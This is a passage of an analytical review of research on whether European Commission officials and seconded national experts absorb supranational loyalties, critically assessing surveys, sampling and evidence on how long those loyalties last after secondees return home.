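They concluded that reorganization mainly affected women and people who had entered after 30. The ranges in the table don't support much confidence in this. The gap is statistically significant for women and not for men, but the two ranges overlap widely, and a rough calculation from the published figures doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The same is true of the two age groups. The study also included only about 40 women, and if they were spread across departments like everyone else, about ten of them went through a reorganization.

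Murdoch and colleagues also interpret the two results in opposite ways. They took the women's stronger reaction as a sign that women are more open to socialization, in both directions. They took the late entrants' stronger reaction as a sign that this group had absorbed the Commission's values less deeply. Each explanation is reasonable alone, and the researchers cite earlier psychology for both. But if a strong reaction can mean either more socialization or less, we can't use it to infer which groups the Commission has changed most.

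Hooghe's finding about young entrants fits the second explanation. If officials who joined in their twenties acquired the Commission's outlook slowly and firmly, a reorganization years later should disturb them less. The estimates suggest this, but a sample of only 59 young entrants is too small to establish it.

### A reorganization is not a posting

The study compares each official with herself over time, so it deals with self-selection on arrival better than any study of a single point in time could. Its weakness is in inferring, from how officials reacted to reorganization, that service had changed them in the first place.

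The direct evidence for change through service is the rise of 0.161 points in intact departments. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce a change at least that large up to one time in ten. The rise also includes the effects of anything else that happened to these officials between 2008 and 2014, including a financial crisis and a new set of commissioners. About a quarter of the sample worked in reorganized departments. Including them reduces the average rise to roughly 0.08 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

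The gap of 0.324 is statistically firmer because events that moved everybody equally cancel out of it. But the effect of six more years in the Commission also cancels out if both groups felt it equally. The gap then measures the effect of a reorganization on opinions. Murdoch and colleagues infer socialization from it because they think reorganizations change opinions by interrupting socialization.

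A more ordinary explanation is that officials were annoyed. The Commission's political leaders had broken up their departments without asking them, and three years later officials answered a survey about whether the College of Commissioners, those same leaders, should become the government of Europe. An official could score lower in 2014 because she had lost confidence in the College, yet be as committed to Europe as before. The researchers mention studies of employees who turn against an employer after an unwelcome surprise, and they count this reaction as part of how socialization reverses. That definition is too broad, since someone who never absorbed her employer's values can also resent a reorganization.

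Annoyance with the College should show mainly in answers to the statement about the College, while a loss of supranational values should also make officials more favorable to the member states as central players. The analysis uses only the average of the answers to the two statements, so it can't separate these possibilities.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without the reorganization. The affected departments handled subjects such as climate, energy, migration and foreign aid, and events in those fields may have changed their staff's views of what Brussels could achieve. Researchers usually check the assumption by testing whether the groups changed in parallel earlier, which requires at least one more survey from before the reorganization.

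The researchers accept that a result based on this 9 per cent may not hold for the Commission as a whole. The study included only officials who answered both surveys and stayed in a department that the researchers could trace, so anyone who moved to another department or left the Commission dropped out. The researchers also point out that officials unhappy with the reorganization may have been keener to fill in the second survey, in which case the true effect is smaller than 0.324. The matched group did contain more people from reorganized departments than the full sample (26 per cent compared with 17). When the researchers allowed one small mismatch in the background answers, they gained up to 48 more people and got similar but less precise results.

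Even taken at face value, the study shows only a shift in opinion about how the EU should distribute power. Murdoch and colleagues place this shift closer to Type I socialization than to Type II, and they suspect that role-playing or imitation explains it. Nobody in the study went home, so it can't show how much of the shift would have lasted if they had. It also doesn't examine what officials do when their former ministry calls about a draft.

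### Who works there, and where

Connolly and Kassim had criticized Hooghe for the same choice of outcome. They objected that her two statements don't separate people who want a federal Europe from people who like the present arrangement, in which the Commission proposes and others decide. They also saw no reason why preferring one form of government should be the test of whether an organization has influenced its staff. An official might devote her career to the Commission and still think it would make a bad government. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to the 2019 study, which they both co-authored.

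Their own article also used the 2014 survey, but included all 5,545 respondents, among them assistants and temporary staff. It used three measures. Respondents averaged 5.85 on a scale from 0 (a union of sovereign states) to 10 (a supranational state). Commitment to Europe was a reason for choosing the Commission for 61 per cent, and 90 per cent agreed that they saw their role, above all else, as working for the interests of the EU.

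Staff with more years in the Commission were less in favour of a supranational state (the first measure) than recent recruits with similar backgrounds, but more likely to say that they worked for the EU's interests (the third). Both effects weakened as the years went on. A researcher who used only the first measure would have concluded that working in the Commission reduces support for European integration. This is a single survey, so the longer-serving staff may always have been different. But the pattern is what one would expect if long service taught people a role and made them less enthusiastic about a supranational Europe.

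Agreement on the third measure should count for somewhat less because the researchers took its wording from the staff rules, so officials who agree may be showing little more than knowledge of their formal duties. The measure is still more relevant than the other two to a dispute with a home government, because it concerns whom officials think they work for.

Temporary and contract staff were also less supportive of a supranational state than permanent administrators. But once Connolly and Kassim controlled for background, these staff were more likely than permanent administrators without management duties to say they worked for the EU's interests. Connolly and Kassim concluded that the Commission had socialized them, because they had not arrived as enthusiasts. That may be right, but staff whose contracts come up for renewal also have a good reason to profess the official view, even in an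 anonymous survey run with their employer's permission.

Location also seems to matter. Commission staff in Luxembourg were about a third of a point less supranational on the 11-point scale than staff in Brussels, and less likely to say they worked above all for the EU. Connolly and Kassim call this a headquarters effect. Some departments have people doing similar jobs in both cities, so the work itself is less likely to explain the difference. People may also have chosen Luxembourg for reasons connected with their views, but the result fits the idea that daily contact at the centre has some influence.

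The evidence on departments is contradictory. Contrary to her expectation, Hooghe found that officials in departments with large budgets or strong legal powers were no more supranational than others. She attributed this to top officials staying in a post for less than five years on average, which gave them little time to absorb a department's culture. In their 2016 article, Connolly and Kassim also found that an official's department made no significant difference on any of their three measures. But *Beyond Organizational Socialization* (Connolly and Kassim 2017), which used a survey with the same 5,545 responses, reported that departments do have an effect, and that it continues after officials leave the department.

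If the later finding held up, it would be important evidence of an effect that lasts after officials leave a department, which role-playing alone can't explain. But a lasting difference could also arise if people with certain views choose certain departments at the start of their careers. And an official who moves between Commission departments keeps her employer and promotion prospects, whereas a secondee who returns to a ministry changes both.

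Suvarierol, Busuioc and Groenleer (2013), in *Working for Europe?*, instead compared people on different kinds of contract in the Commission and in the EU's agencies, the specialized bodies that work at arm's length from it. According to Connolly and Kassim's summary, they drew on interviews and surveys with 279 people, including 82 Commission officials, 67 agency staff and 90 Dutch secondees. They argued that a career arrangement shapes how a person deals with the organization, and that different arrangements therefore produce different kinds of socialization. On this view, one can't apply findings about officials with jobs for life to colleagues who will leave in three years.

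## National experts during their secondment to the Commission

Secondees lack nearly everything that made the Commission's permanent officials good candidates for socialization. They take no entrance examination, cannot hope for promotion in Brussels, and know roughly when they will leave. They are also numerous: *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?* (Suvarierol and van den Berg) reports 1,077 in the mid-2000s, equal to nearly a tenth of the Commission's policy officials. *The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol) reports 1,132 in January 2007, and there were 1,098 in early 2011.

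*Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal, 2005) quotes the Commission's decision of February 2004, which required secondees to act "solely with the interest of the Commission in mind". Under the same decision, they remained employed and paid by their home employer but could take no instructions from home. They could not represent the Commission or commit it to anything. Mette, the Danish toxicologist, could attend a meeting with solvent manufacturers only if she accompanied a Commission official or temporary agent, or if she went alone just to observe or gather information. Earlier rules had given secondees the same rights and obligations as officials, so the 2004 decision lowered their status.

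The longest permitted stay grew from three years in Trondal's 2001 account to four in the mid-2000s and six by 2011. Actual stays were often much shorter. Among 90 current and former Dutch secondees, about half had terms of less than two years, and only a fifth had terms of more than three. The newcomers Hooghe studied spent their first months working out how the Commission operated. Many secondees therefore presumably left fairly soon after they had learned how it worked.

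The Commission has used seconded staff since it began, though accounts differ on whether Monnet wanted them. Trondal's 2001 paper reported that Monnet rejected temporary, delegated staff. Trondal's later papers cite François Duchêne's biography of Monnet for nearly the opposite claim, that Monnet wanted the High Authority to rely on a flexible staff of top experts on secondment. Both accounts could be right if Monnet disliked governments choosing and directing the staff but was happy to borrow experts temporarily.

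By the mid-2000s, governments had limited control over the choice of secondees. A Commission unit advertised its vacancy through the member states' permanent representations (their diplomatic missions to the EU), drew up a shortlist and usually held interviews. A government that wanted a loyal agent in a particular unit could propose a candidate, but the Commission made the decision. According to Trondal, Commission departments or the secondees themselves seem to have initiated most secondments.

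### Which employer should count for more

In 2001, Trondal thought that secondees' primary affiliation was to their home ministries. By 2005, he was arguing that they transfer it to the Commission for the length of the posting, because they spend their working days there under its instructions.

This affects how much Trondal's findings prove. A secondee who sides with the Commission is surprising only if the ministry is her primary affiliation, because the theory predicts that she will side with whichever organization is primary. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys later still described secondees as the Commission staff least likely to be independent of governments, but that description is too strong on Trondal's newer view of affiliation.

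A secondee who expects to go home might still side with the Commission, because her head of unit there sets her tasks and controls her access to the rest of the hierarchy. Open partisanship would also reduce her influence. One Dutch secondee told Suvarierol and van den Berg that "the more you sound as a representative of the Netherlands, the less your authority". Trondal also quotes the anthropologist Cris Shore, who found that most secondees hoped to stay after their term. This gives them a career reason to please the Commission, even though it can't promote them while they are secondees.

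The same Dutch secondee described the Commission as the boss but, because they would be going back, still took Dutch interests into consideration and was careful about criticizing the Netherlands. Trondal (2006), in *An Institutional Perspective on Representation*, notes that a government may also recall a secondee who strays too far from its interests.

These threats should change her conduct only if the ministry can find out what she did, cares about the file, and has a say over her next job. If no Danish company makes the solvent Mette is working on, the ministry has little reason to punish or reward her. If her old superiors never call, they won't know what she argued for. Her incentive to please them should be strongest when a valuable national industry is at stake, the ministry follows the file closely, and she has a few months left in Brussels and no prospect of another post there.

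### Seventy-one replies, mostly from Swedes and Norwegians

In 2004, Trondal sent a questionnaire to 125 secondees and received 71 replies, including 36 from Swedes and 20 from Norwegians. Trondal also interviewed 22 secondees the following winter. Norway isn't in the EU, so its government has no vote on the proposals that its secondees help to draft. That could make the secondees less useful to Norway, or more useful, since it has few other ways to influence a proposal.

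Secondees used a five-point scale to rate how often they were in contact with various bodies, how much they coordinated with them, and how much they emphasized the bodies' proposals and arguments. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top two answers.

| Body | Frequent contact | Much coordination | Much emphasis on its views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Director in own department | 18 | 71 | 87 |
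| Home government | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Home ministries and agencies in the same field | 6 (ministries), 21 (agencies) | 15 | 19 |
| Governments of other countries | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Other countries' ministries and agencies in the same field | 29 | 21 | 27 |

Trondal concluded that secondees were largely independent of their home governments. His figures partly support this, but his categories make national ties look weaker than they were. He classified contact with home bodies in the secondee's own field as "departmental", along with contact between colleagues in the same unit. If a Danish secondee working on solvents called the Danish environment agency about them, her call would not count as a national contact, although it is the kind of call that would worry a rival government.

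Trondal also pointed out that secondees dealt with other governments more than with their own. But that compares one government with many, since the EU had 25 member states by the end of 2004. Secondees probably had much more contact with their home government than with any other single government.

About four in five secondees, though, did not have frequent contact with institutions at home, even counting their home agencies. In interviews, one secondee likewise reported almost no contact with the ministry at home, and another said that nationality was interesting only over a cup of coffee.

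Only 3 per cent of the secondees strongly agreed that they put forward proposals they thought were best for their country. By contrast, 87 per cent strongly agreed that they put forward what was in the interests of the EU, and 84 per cent what seemed best on the basis of their professional expertise. At least about 70 per cent must have strongly agreed with both of these last two statements. A toxicologist who thinks a limit is scientifically right will usually also think it is good for Europe, so we can't tell from her answers which consideration she would give up if the two conflicted.

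Trondal reports that secondees rarely felt a conflict of loyalty. This is good news for the Commission, but it also means that most were describing ordinary work that had not tested their loyalty.

### What secondees said about one another

Trondal also asked secondees how they saw secondees from other countries. Six per cent strongly agreed that these colleagues acted as government representatives, 33 per cent chose the middle answer, "both/and", and 61 per cent strongly disagreed. Almost four in ten therefore saw at least some national representation in their colleagues, though hardly any strongly claimed it as a motive of their own.

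This gap doesn't show that people lied about themselves, because the two questions were worded differently and the 3 per cent leaves out anyone who gave the middle answer about their own proposals. Secondees also couldn't hear each other's phone calls, so some of what they reported about colleagues was presumably based on reputation or guesswork. Still, people tend to be franker about their colleagues than about themselves, so these reports are a good reason not to take the 3 per cent literally.

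Colleagues' answers also show that the supranational role was limited. While 74 per cent strongly agreed that other secondees acted as independent experts, and the same share that they represented their department or unit, only 39 per cent strongly agreed that they represented the Commission. If the colleagues were right, the typical secondee had stopped acting for her government but had not become an advocate for Europe. She worked for her unit and followed her training. That may be enough for a body whose members mainly fear that staff will favour their own countries.

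### Did the Commission cause it?

Most of Trondal's respondents had favoured European cooperation before they arrived, and 52 per cent said that their attitudes hadn't changed. Most of those whose attitudes had changed became more favourable. Longer-serving secondees were more likely to report such a change, with a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Length of service therefore accounts for about 11 per cent (0.33²) of the variation in the answers. In a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5.

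A longer stay may make secondees like Europe more, but liking Europe may also lead them to stay longer, because those who enjoy working for the Commission are more likely to ask for an extension. The respondents also had to recall their earlier views, which people often do badly.

Trondal (2007) then used regression, apparently on data from the same survey, to examine which factors were associated with a supranational role among secondees. He found three sources: socialization inside the Commission, the way the Commission is organized, and incompatibility between the Commission and the home organization. In theory, incompatibility matters because an unfamiliar workplace forces people to change their habits. A Swedish official, for example, might have to work in French beside people from ten countries, or take on a subject she hadn't handled at home.

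In the working-paper version, Trondal also reported no robust evidence that socialization before the posting mattered. If it did not matter, that would answer much of the worry about self-selection. But with about 70 respondents, a simple correlation has to reach roughly 0.23 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Most of the respondents had also arrived with favourable views, which left little variation to analyse.

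He was more cautious in his 2005 paper, where he acknowledged that secondees' supranational identities might come as much from earlier international experience as from the Commission. This interpretation seems better given such a small sample. Connolly and Kassim similarly complain that research on the Commission in general often relies on a few people or on one subgroup of staff.

### The survey of all 1,098

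Between January and April 2011, Murdoch, Trondal and Geys ran a web survey of every secondee then working in the Commission, so they no longer relied on a list made up largely of Scandinavians. About 400 of the 1,098 replied, or 36 per cent. But secondees who were quietly working for their governments had little reason to answer questions about it, so they may be underrepresented in the results.

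Secondees leaned towards the Commission over their own governments on two measures. The researchers asked each secondee how far she felt she acted as a representative of the Commission in her daily work, and how far as a representative of her country's government. They also asked how much emphasis she put on the best interests of each when making a proposal. For both measures, they subtracted the government score from the Commission score, so zero meant that the two counted equally and a positive score meant that the Commission counted for more.

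The wording could have biased the answers in either direction. Secondees' contracts required them to serve only the Commission's interests, so an answer that favoured their own country came close to admitting a breach. But the rules of the mid-2000s also said that they could not represent the Commission, so someone who read "representative" in this formal sense might have given it a low score.

Subtracting one score from the other also loses information. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, someone who gave 5 to both the Commission and Denmark would score zero, as would someone who gave 1 to both. The first has two strong attachments that might conflict, while the second may care only about their specialty. This matters for the survey's finding that secondees from federal states reported weaker attachment both to their country and to the Commission. Trondal and colleagues suggest that these officials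 may feel loyal to their region instead, but they had no data to check this.

The result for federal states also fits poorly with Hooghe's finding that senior permanent officials from those states supported the Commission more than other officials did. However, the two studies measured different things. An official can believe that the Commission should have more power without feeling that she represents it at work.

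### Trojan horses and revolving doors

Governments have long suspected each other of using secondees as Trojan horses, officials who work inside the Commission for the benefit of the state that sent them. In *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (2015), Trondal, Murdoch and Geys used the 2011 survey to test when this was likely. They found only weak support for their "revolving door" hypothesis, that secondees who expect to return home will avoid offending their old employer and so act less independently.

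Secondees who become attached to the Commission will often try to stay there, so those who plan to go home would look more national than the rest even if fear for their careers had no effect on anyone. Since the link between expecting to return and national loyalty was weak despite this, the expectation of return probably mattered less in 2011 than one would guess from the terms of employment.

A possible but less reassuring explanation for the revolving door's small effect is that few ministries paid attention to what their secondees did in Brussels, so few could reward or punish them for it. If so, the finding wouldn't apply to a project that governments followed closely, as they surely would a joint project to build frontier AI.

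The survey found firmer support for the importance of equal treatment. Secondees who felt the Commission treated them like permanent staff acted more in line with its roles than those who felt it treated them differently. An official who goes to the same meetings as her colleagues and gets equally serious files has more chance to learn their role, and more reason to think of it as hers, than one who is left out and so keeps being reminded that she belongs elsewhere.

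But secondees' attachment to the Commission could also affect how they are treated, or how they think they are treated. A head of unit may give better files to a secondee who already behaves like a Commission official, and people who feel attached to an organization may be less inclined to notice slights. The Commission could test this by varying the treatment, for example by giving secondees in some units full access to meetings a year earlier than those in others, and comparing their answers afterwards.

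If equal treatment creates attachment, it conflicts with some of the Commission's safeguards. The 2004 rules limited what secondees could do alone at outside meetings and kept them from speaking for the Commission. Such limits reduce the harm a disloyal secondee can do, but they also set every secondee apart from permanent staff. An institution that trusts secondees more risks harm from a few of them but may gain the commitment of the others. The 2011 survey can't show whether the added commitment would outweigh the harm, because it measured commitment but not harm.

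### Calculation and role-playing in the same person

Murdoch and Geys's *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?* (2012) used the same survey to ask why secondees saw their behaviour as they did. Scholars had mostly explained it by either the pursuit of advantage or socialization. Murdoch and Geys found that cost-benefit calculation and role-playing often influenced secondees at the same time. Whether both did depended on the secondees' education, how long they had previously been embedded in an organization, and how new they were to their situation.

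Mette, for example, may support the common position on solvents partly because people in her unit do, and partly because her head of unit's good opinion will get her a more interesting file in the spring. She may not know which reason matters more. The tests that Lewis proposed for ambassadors would be hard to apply to her because they depend on moments when the role and the payoff call for different behavior, and such moments are rare in a quiet technical unit.

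Which of the two is stronger matters little for the longer-term question, because neither should last long after the posting ends. The combination that Murdoch and Geys found can explain why secondees behave as good Commission officials even if no one has persuaded them to put the common interest first.

### Where the home country still shows

The averages from 2011 hide differences between countries. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys (2016) examined these differences in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, using the theory of representative bureaucracy. In this theory, officials represent a population passively when they resemble it in background, and actively when they promote its interests or preferences.

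The secondees did not resemble the population of the 27 states then in the EU. But those from countries that preferred national over European control of regulation and policy were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their government. Murdoch and colleagues called this a potential for active representation. The word "potential" is appropriate because they measured how secondees saw their role, not how they acted.

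Several things could explain the pattern. Sceptical governments might put forward more dependable candidates. Officials who grow up in a country that distrusts Brussels might bring some of that distrust with them, as Hooghe's work on permanent staff would suggest. Or they might know that their superiors at home are more likely to object to what the Commission does. If the last explanation is right, the revolving door matters for some countries, even though it had little effect across the whole group.

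This variation matters more than the average for a body that several states run together. If most members are content to share power but one is not, the others will worry about its staff, and the survey suggests that those staff are the most likely to see themselves as delegates. The ranking of countries will have changed since 2011, and Britain has left the EU, but the connection between a country's attitude to sharing power and how its experts see their role may well have lasted.

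### Attentive and inattentive governments

The Dutch government used secondment to get more Dutch staff into the Commission. For years, the Netherlands had fewer permanent officials there than its size would justify, partly because Dutch candidates weren't used to competitive examinations and did badly in them. The government introduced training courses and put an official in its Brussels mission in charge of Dutch appointments. Secondment was a safer way to secure posts because it avoided the examination. It also let the government send what Suvarierol and van den Berg call the "right persons", who could make a good impression and lead the Commission to ask for more Dutch experts.

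By the mid-2000s, the Netherlands had 3.6 per cent of the EU's population but supplied 62 secondees, or 5.8 per cent of the total. It spent an estimated 3 million euros a year on the salaries of seconded officials. Suvarierol and van den Berg credit the Dutch strategy only partly. They also point out that Brussels is close enough for Dutch officials to keep a life at home, and that the Netherlands had a lot of expertise the Commission wanted, in fields such as transport, agriculture and financial markets. A government that tries to place its officials doesn't necessarily instruct them once they are there.

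Suvarierol and van den Berg questioned 46 of the 62 Dutch secondees then in Brussels, and a majority reported drawing on their Dutch networks every week. This looks very different from Trondal's results, but he asked about ministries and agencies, while a network of former colleagues includes people one calls for a quick technical answer. The two surveys may partly describe the same habits in different terms.

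Northern governments seem to have been less attentive. An evaluation in 2000 by the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, to which Norway and Iceland belong, found that secondees got very little feedback from their home governments and had expected closer contact with their employers. Trondal found the phrase "out of sight, out of mind" both in a Swedish government evaluation and in a report by the Liaison Committee for National Experts. These complaints come from the secondees, and their ministries might disagree. But secondees who feel that nobody at home is interested in their work are unlikely to slant it to please someone there.

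The evidence that France and Britain actively managed their secondees is weaker. The early French demand for a Commission of delegated officials shows that the French government once saw an advantage in having its own people there, but not how later governments handled secondees. British secondees had their own handbook in 2002, but the liaison committee published it and its title called it unofficial, so it is hardly evidence that the British government directed them.

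Trondal's survey can't fill this gap. Only one of his respondents was French, and none gave Britain as their country. His question about the roles of other secondees grouped all foreign colleagues together, so even the 33 per cent who gave the middle answer weren't singling out any particular government.

### Drafts and phone calls

As Trondal argued, how officials see their roles matters because it influences their behaviour, particularly when they have discretion. But only 25 per cent of the secondees in his survey strongly agreed that they were free to put forward the proposals they preferred. Most coordinated their proposals with their department's leadership and with other units that had an interest in the subject. If Mette tried to write a Danish exemption into the solvent rules, it would have to get past her head of unit and probably several other people. The Commission can therefore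 be fairly safe from biased proposals even if a secondee's loyalty never changes.

Information is much harder to control. Mette doesn't need anyone's approval to phone a friend in Copenhagen and describe the draft. Her contacts are also part of her value to the Commission. Suvarierol and van den Berg point out that it can use secondees to find out whether a government is likely to accept a proposal. The same phone call might help the Commission avoid a pointless fight or give Danish manufacturers a month's head start on their competitors. The effect depends on what she says and whether her head of unit would have agreed to it.

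Counts of contacts don't distinguish between the two calls, and questions about roles don't cover either. Trondal and colleagues concede that people may not always act on the roles they report. A more direct test would be to compare how early national ministries learn about drafts written in units where they have a secondee and in similar units where they don't. If they learned no earlier when they had a secondee, that would be better evidence of loyalty under pressure than another survey in which secondees report that they work for Europe.

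## National experts after they return home

When Mette's three years in Brussels end, her superiors in Copenhagen start setting her tasks again, and only convictions she acquired at the Commission should last long after that. Finding out whether secondees bring such convictions home requires questioning them after they return, which researchers have rarely done.

Trondal and colleagues surveyed former secondees from one country, the Netherlands. *The Compound Machinery of Government* combines three surveys. The first is the mainly Nordic survey of 2004, in which they now counted 72 replies, one more than before. The second covered 46 Dutch secondees in post. The third went to Dutch officials who had finished a secondment, nearly all of them between 2001 and 2005. The researchers also interviewed 50 people: 22 Nordic secondees, eight Dutch secondees in post and 20 who had left.

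They report that 51 former secondees answered. But Suvarierol and van den Berg, who collected the Dutch data, described the same survey in more detail in a chapter of *The New Eurocrats* (Geuijen, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2008). They reached 51 people, 44 of whom filled in the questionnaire. The loyalty results come from about 41.

### Loyal to whom, in which job

The researchers asked each person whom they felt loyal to "in your current function". The table gives the percentage of Dutch respondents who reported very or fairly strong loyalty. The last column is a rough calculation from the published percentages and group sizes.

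| Loyalty to | In post | Returned or moved on | Difference, with approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission as a whole | 70 | 42 | −28 (−48 to −8) |
| Their Commission department | 96 | 48 | −48 (−64 to −32) |
| The EU system as a whole | 63 | 70 | +7 (−13 to +27) |
| The home state or its administration | 33 | 72 | +39 (+20 to +58) |
| The national government | 13 | 45 | +32 (+14 to +50) |
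| The home ministry (for former secondees, their present one) | 73 | 77 | +4 (−14 to +22) |
| Their professional community | 71 | 81 | +10 (−8 to +28) |

Loyalty to the Commission was much lower among former secondees than among those still in post, and loyalty to their Commission department was only half as common. Loyalty to the Dutch state was more than twice as common, and loyalty to the government more than three times as common. Trondal and colleagues explain this by the secondees' primary affiliation, which shifts back home when they return. The answers about immediate units fit this explanation well. Of the secondees in post, 98 per cent felt loyal to their unit in Brussels, and 90 per cent of the former secondees felt loyal to the unit they had since joined.

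Professional loyalty differed little between the groups, as one would expect, since experts keep the same profession when they move to another organization. A joint body that relied on its experts' professional standards would therefore be relying on standards they probably had before they arrived and will keep after they leave.

The figures for the home ministry fit less well with the idea that secondees set their national ties aside in Brussels. Few of those in post felt strong loyalty to the Dutch state, but 73 per cent felt it to the ministry that had sent them. Since 70 per cent felt strong loyalty to the Commission, at least 43 per cent felt it to both the ministry and the Commission (70 + 73 − 100). The researchers classified loyalty to the ministry as "departmental", as Trondal had done with contacts in the secondee's own field, so they didn't count it as a national tie. On this measure,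 the Dutch secondees seem to have kept their loyalty to the ministry and added one to the Commission.

Some of the contrast also comes from the wording of the question. Someone who works for a Dutch ministry and says that she is loyal to the Dutch state "in her current function" may only be describing her job. She could believe that the common European interest should come first and still give that answer, because the ministry doesn't pay her to act on that belief. The answers therefore reflect how people see their roles more than what they believe, and roles change with the post almost by definition.

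Seen this way, it is surprising that as many as 42 per cent still reported strong loyalty to the Commission. At most three of them had gone to work for the Commission or another international organization. Even without those three, more than a third of the other respondents reported strong loyalty to the Commission.

### Half of ninety-one people

The two Dutch columns in the table describe different people, so they do not show whether anyone's loyalties changed. Groups of secondees can differ considerably even in the same kind of post. Only 9 per cent of the mainly Nordic group reported strong loyalty to their home state, compared with 33 per cent of the Dutch in post, although the researchers had not expected nationality to matter much. Returning home cannot explain this 24-point difference, because both groups were still in post.

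The current and former secondees were all Dutch, which should make the two groups more alike. The researchers interviewed both in early 2006, so a change in Dutch opinion about Europe would have reached both. But five of the 41 current secondees whose rank is known had held one of the top ranks before leaving The Hague, while none of the former secondees had. The Dutch government had also begun to pay more attention to its secondees, and its mission in Brussels had started organizing receptions and conferences for them. This attention should have strengthened the current secondees' loyalty to the Dutch state, so it can't explain why they reported weaker loyalty than the former secondees.

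The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem. No complete list of former secondees existed, so Suvarierol and van den Berg used snowballing, in which each person found can lead to others. They put the whole group at 91 people, of whom they reached 51 (56 per cent) and received answers from 44 (48 per cent). The response rate of 86 per cent in both publications is 44 out of 51, which leaves out the 40 people who could not be found.

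A lopsided sample distorts frequencies, so the researchers were wrong to think that reporting only simple figures, such as frequencies and medians, kept the harm from snowballing small. Snowballing tends to find people who kept in touch with other former secondees, and officials who went back to a ministry in The Hague are easier to trace than those who joined a company abroad. The missing half probably felt less loyal to the Dutch state than those who answered.

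If everyone missing from the loyalty results felt exactly as the secondees in post did, loyalty to the home state among all 91 would be about 51 per cent, not 72, and loyalty to the Commission about 57 per cent, not 42. The differences from the secondees in post would shrink to 18 and 13 points. The direction of the result therefore holds under a fairly harsh assumption, but its size is very uncertain.

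### Sticky loyalty to the EU

Trondal and colleagues conclude that "any long-lasting effect of socialization within the Commission is largely absent". In the same article, they call former secondees' loyalty to the EU as a whole "rather sticky and enduring", and say that socialization mainly creates this wider loyalty. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a posting that creates a lasting loyalty to the EU has a long-lasting effect.

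The survey can't show whether the posting created this loyalty. Strong loyalty to the EU among 63 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other could mean that the Commission had permanently won people over, or that they had felt that way since university. The researchers acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the pattern. The study needed a comparison group of Dutch officials who had never gone to Brussels. The secondees' 70 per cent would call for an explanation if 40 per cent of that group had felt strong loyalty to the EU, but not if 70 per cent had.

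Loyalty to "the EU system as a whole" also demands little of an official, because the member states belong to that system. On most working days, a Dutch official can be loyal to both it and the Dutch state without having to choose. At least 42 per cent of the former secondees felt strong loyalty to both. Loyalty to the Commission is more demanding, because the Commission can take the Dutch government to court, and this loyalty was less common among people who had left.

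The conclusion that lasting effects are largely absent therefore fits loyalty to the Commission reasonably well, although 42 per cent is far from zero. The evidence on loyalty to the EU is compatible with either a lasting effect or no lasting effect.

In interviews, many said they had become more critical of their home organizations' positions. One said that you acquire "a European mindset", learn to notice the interests of other member states and then look for what is best for Europe. A former secondee blamed poor guidance from The Hague for a shift in loyalty, saying that after three years with little contact, secondees felt closer to the Commission than to their own government.

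The habit of asking how a proposal will look to another government, such as Portugal's, could well outlast any attachment to the Commission, though the surveys did not measure this habit. A returned Dutch official could use it either to build a common position or to get a better deal for the Netherlands.

### What former secondees were willing to tell

Former secondees no longer have to please a head of unit, and some of the Dutch ones spoke frankly about their secondments. One said they had been an independent expert but "also used by my head of unit" to leak information to the Dutch organization. Another told Suvarierol and van den Berg that a secondee can warn colleagues at home about the Commission's plans, who then have time to look for allies, draft amendments or prepare what this person called sabotage strategies.

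A third secondee had to assess documents that their own department had sent to the Commission, and reviewed them critically. The department didn't appreciate this, but the secondee thought the criticism had saved it from big blunders, since the Commission would not even have considered some of the documents as they stood. The same person had confronted another Dutch secondee, who admitted to favouring the Netherlands.

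By contrast, a fourth former secondee's department in The Hague told its staff to avoid contact with the secondee in Brussels, because classified information might pass between them.

These stories are closer to evidence of how secondees behaved than anything in the loyalty table, but most are ambiguous. Passing on information at a head of unit's request is not disloyal to that head of unit, even if the Commission's rules forbade it. The secondee who read Dutch documents strictly was helping both the department and the Commission, so we don't learn which the secondee would have put first if the two had conflicted. Only the secondee who favoured the Netherlands clearly broke the rules, and that story is second-hand. We can't tell from twenty interviews how common such cases were.

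In the survey, 86 per cent of the former Dutch secondees described secondees as independent experts, and 7 per cent as representatives of their member states. Yet officials from the same country and roughly the same years told stories of leaks and favouritism, which is a reason for some caution about general descriptions of secondees.

### "Are you still alive?"

Many Dutch secondees felt that nobody at home was waiting for them. One sent a newsletter from Brussels to colleagues in The Hague and regularly went back for events held for officials abroad, but senior managers took little notice. Another's boss came to visit someone in the same Commission department and didn't think of stopping by. A secondee still in Brussels expected the ministry to ask, "Are you still alive?" on their return and then look for something for them to do.

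Part of the difficulty was that Dutch secondees kept the same rank throughout the posting, while colleagues who stayed in The Hague remained visible and could be promoted. Suvarierol and van den Berg compared former secondees' ranks just before the posting with their ranks at the time of the survey, on average 3.75 years later. They found that 57 per cent had the same rank, 29 per cent had moved up one, 11 per cent had moved up two, and one person had moved down. The average gain was about half a rank.

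The researchers call this unspectacular and conclude that secondment had harmed some careers. That may be true, but they had no figures for similar officials who stayed at home, so half a rank could be slow or normal. When asked whether the posting had advanced their careers, 51 per cent of the former secondees said no or "rather the opposite". The other 49 per cent include everyone who saw an advantage "to a limited degree". A 2002 survey by the secondees' liaison committee also found career problems among former secondees from various member states, so the Dutch ministries were probably not unusual.

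In the 2011 survey, expecting to go home had a weak effect on secondees. One possible explanation is that few ministries paid attention to what their secondees did, which fits the neglect that Dutch secondees described.

At the time of the survey, 27 of 43 former secondees, or 63 per cent, worked for the organization that had sent them. The other 16 had spread out:

| Where the other 16 were | Number |
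|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the public sector | 4 |
| Private companies | 4 |
| Semi-public organizations | 3 |
| The Commission or another international organization | 3 |
| Retired | 2 |

The 63 per cent is the share of former secondees who were still with their home employer, on average about two years after the posting ended. Suvarierol and van den Berg treat it as the share who returned, but some of the others had returned and then resigned. One former secondee said that most people leave within a year of returning, for employers who value their experience in Brussels. Snowball sampling probably missed more of those who left than of those who stayed, so the true share may be lower.

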